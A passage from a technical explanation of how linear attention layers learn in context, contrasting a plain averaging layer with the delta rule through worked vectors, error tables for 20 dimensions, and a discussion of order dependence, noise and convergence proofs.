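examples. For g = 0.96 this is 49, which leaves an error of 0.30 in 20 dimensions. A gate that depends on the tokens could stay open when nothing has changed, but the theory for a fixed g does not cover this case.

#### The delta rule

A layer with the delta rule first checks what its stored vector v predicts for the new input, and then corrects only the difference:

v ← v + η (y_i − v·x_i) x_i.

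This update is one gradient step on one example, as in online gradient descent, which is one of Fu and colleagues' comparison algorithms. With η = 1/|x_i|², the new v fits the latest example exactly. On the opening prompt, the two rules store the following vectors.

| After example | Plain running total | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (2, −1) |

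The third example matches what the delta rule has already stored, so v stays at the correct task vector and the prediction is 4. The plain layer still adds the example, divides by 3, and predicts 3.

When the labels are noiseless and the inputs vary equally in all directions, each delta-rule step removes on average 1/d of the remaining squared error, so the normalised error after N examples is (1 − 1/d)ᴺ.

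| Examples, d = 20 | Trained linear layer | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.006 |

With this step size, multiplying all inputs by the same number also leaves every delta-rule update of v unchanged, because the step size adjusts to compensate. This form of linear attention therefore avoids the reduced layer's large error on rescaled inputs.

The delta rule also has drawbacks. Its prediction depends on the order of the examples, and swapping the second and third examples of the opening prompt lowers it from 4 to 2.5. The rule also fits every new label exactly, including its noise. In 20 dimensions, the error beyond the unavoidable noise levels off at about 1.1ρ, however long the prompt is. The trained linear layer averages the noise away if its training and test prompts are both long. A smaller η would reduce the noise in the delta rule's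 estimate but slow the learning.

The convergence proof for the reduced layer does not carry over directly to the delta rule. In that proof, the prediction depends on the examples only through the average β, so fourth moments of the inputs are enough to compute the loss. With the delta rule, each example multiplies the result of all earlier corrections, so the loss involves products over the whole prompt. In a language model, the layer also has to learn the keys and values, which are features of text, along with the rule for combining them.
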